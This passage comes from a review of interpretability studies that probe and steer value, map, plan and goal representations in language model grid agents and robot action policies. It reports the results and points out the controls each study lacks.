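The researchers then ran whole tasks, using the value probe to select an action and the natural direction to push the model towards it. On 100 grid maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Average WebShop rewards also rose, with the largest gain, from 0.358 to 0.452, for the larger Qwen model. These runs had no control with random pushes, which matters because the models often got stuck moving back and forth between two cells, and almost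 any disturbance might sometimes break such a loop.

It is also uncertain whether pushing along the natural direction changes value itself. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a cell changes the map as well as the distances. The push might therefore change the model's choice by making it treat a route as blocked.

### Decoded maps, plans and distances

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B choose moves one at a time on grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The prompt contained the whole grid. They recorded the model's activity before it wrote its reasoning and again just before it gave its move.

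Their probe took this activity and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying it to every cell produced a map, with about 75% of cells correct before reasoning and 60% afterwards. The predicted goal position was on average less than two cells from the true one, even in the largest grids. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was 39.1% accurate, compared with 75.7% for their probe, so this information was harder to extract than the values in Luo and colleagues' smaller grids.

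A move that looks like a mistake may be sensible if the model is acting on an inaccurate map. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them, but about 87% were among the best moves on the true grid, so the decoded map explained the model's behaviour less well overall. It was mainly useful for explaining mistakes, since 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because two of the four moves often lead equally directly to the goal.

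A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. It identified the first move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but this is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps. After reasoning, long sequences were harder to decode, which suggests that the activity then reflected mainly the next move.

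Probes also estimated the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps. This does not show that the model represents distance separately from value, because the best achievable value in these grids depends only on distance, as Arghal and colleagues recognise.

Interventions gave a clearer result than the probes. The researchers took activity from a run with the goal or agent in a different place and copied it into the original run. In 456 attempts, copying it at any one of three layers never changed the model's move, even at the parts of the prompt that described the grid. Copying the grid activity at every layer always changed the move, but this comes close to replacing the prompt, so it does not show where the model stores its goal. In the maze network, by contrast, editing a single number was often enough to redirect the agent.

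### Value-like signals in robot policies

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn to imitate actions and receive no reward. The researchers collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks, such as pushing a plate or putting a bottle in a wine rack. Each moment of a successful attempt got the score

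v = 0.99^(steps remaining)

so the score was 1 at the end and 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. Every moment of a failed attempt scored zero. Linear probes then predicted these scores from different kinds of input:

| Input to the probe | Variation explained in unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 55% |
| DINOv2, an image model | 51% |
| CLIP, an image and text model | 51% |
| A random projection, with no learned features | 39% |
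| Share of the attempt completed | 3% |
| Identity of the task | 0% |

The last two rows show that neither elapsed time nor the task's identity was enough to predict the score. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, where one moment had a clearly higher score. The Pi0.5 probe ranked 94% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and variants of the probe averaged 92%. With the labels shuffled, accuracy fell to 50%.

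These controls do not show that the signal is specific to the policy, because activity in DINOv2 and CLIP, neither of which operates a robot, predicted success almost as well. An image of a gripper close to the plate may be enough to suggest that the attempt is going well. On another benchmark, RobotWin, the probes' predictions for unfamiliar tasks were worse than always guessing the average.

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the goal by changing the instruction but not the image. If the probe measured value for the instructed task, its score should usually fall when the instruction no longer matched what the robot was doing. The average score fell with one version of the probe but rose slightly with two others. In the version where the average fell, the score fell for the wine rack but rose for opening a drawer. The probe therefore responded to the instruction but did not consistently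 measure progress towards the instructed goal.

Selecting actions with the probe and a simulator improved performance on some tasks. At each decision, the experimenters sampled 16 possible movement sequences from Pi0.5 and ran the first five actions of each in the simulator. The selector gave priority to sequences that succeeded there, and otherwise combined the simulator's reward with the probe's score. Success at pushing the plate rose to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for a random choice among the samples and 26.7% for the policy's usual choice. Performance also improved on the wine-rack task, but hardly changed on opening the middle drawer. The probe's contribution is unknown because there was no comparison that used the simulator alone.

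### Whether the designs separate value from target

As in the T-maze, separating value from target takes two comparisons, each of which changes one and keeps the other the same.

| Study | Value changed, same target | Target changed, same value |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, as the model worked on one problem | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes, by blocking one cell | No |
| Arghal and colleagues | Not as a separate test | Yes, but only in tests of behaviour |
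| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, between attempts at the same task | No, because a new instruction can change both |

None of the four studies made both comparisons while recording activity, so none separated the value signal from the target signal. Luo and colleagues came closest to isolating the value signal, because their paired prompts kept the goal fixed while the distances changed. But they did not look for a separate target signal that stayed constant.

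Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated their grids to check that the model did not favour particular layouts. This moved the goal without changing the length of the best route, and the model performed about equally well on the altered grids. If researchers recorded the model's activity on the original and reflected grids, the output of a value probe should stay the same while that of a target probe moves with the goal. Blocking a cell to lengthen the route should change the value probe's output but not the target probe's.

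A probe that passed both tests could still be detecting where the prompt places the goal, much as the maze network's channels probably detect the cheese. Another of Arghal and colleagues' tests could help with this problem. They added a useless key to grids that had no door, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. When the model heads for the key, a signal for its own target should point to the key, while a signal for the marked goal should still point to that goal. Researchers would also have to check whether the key had raised the predicted value of its route, because the model may have mistakenly treated the key as worth having.
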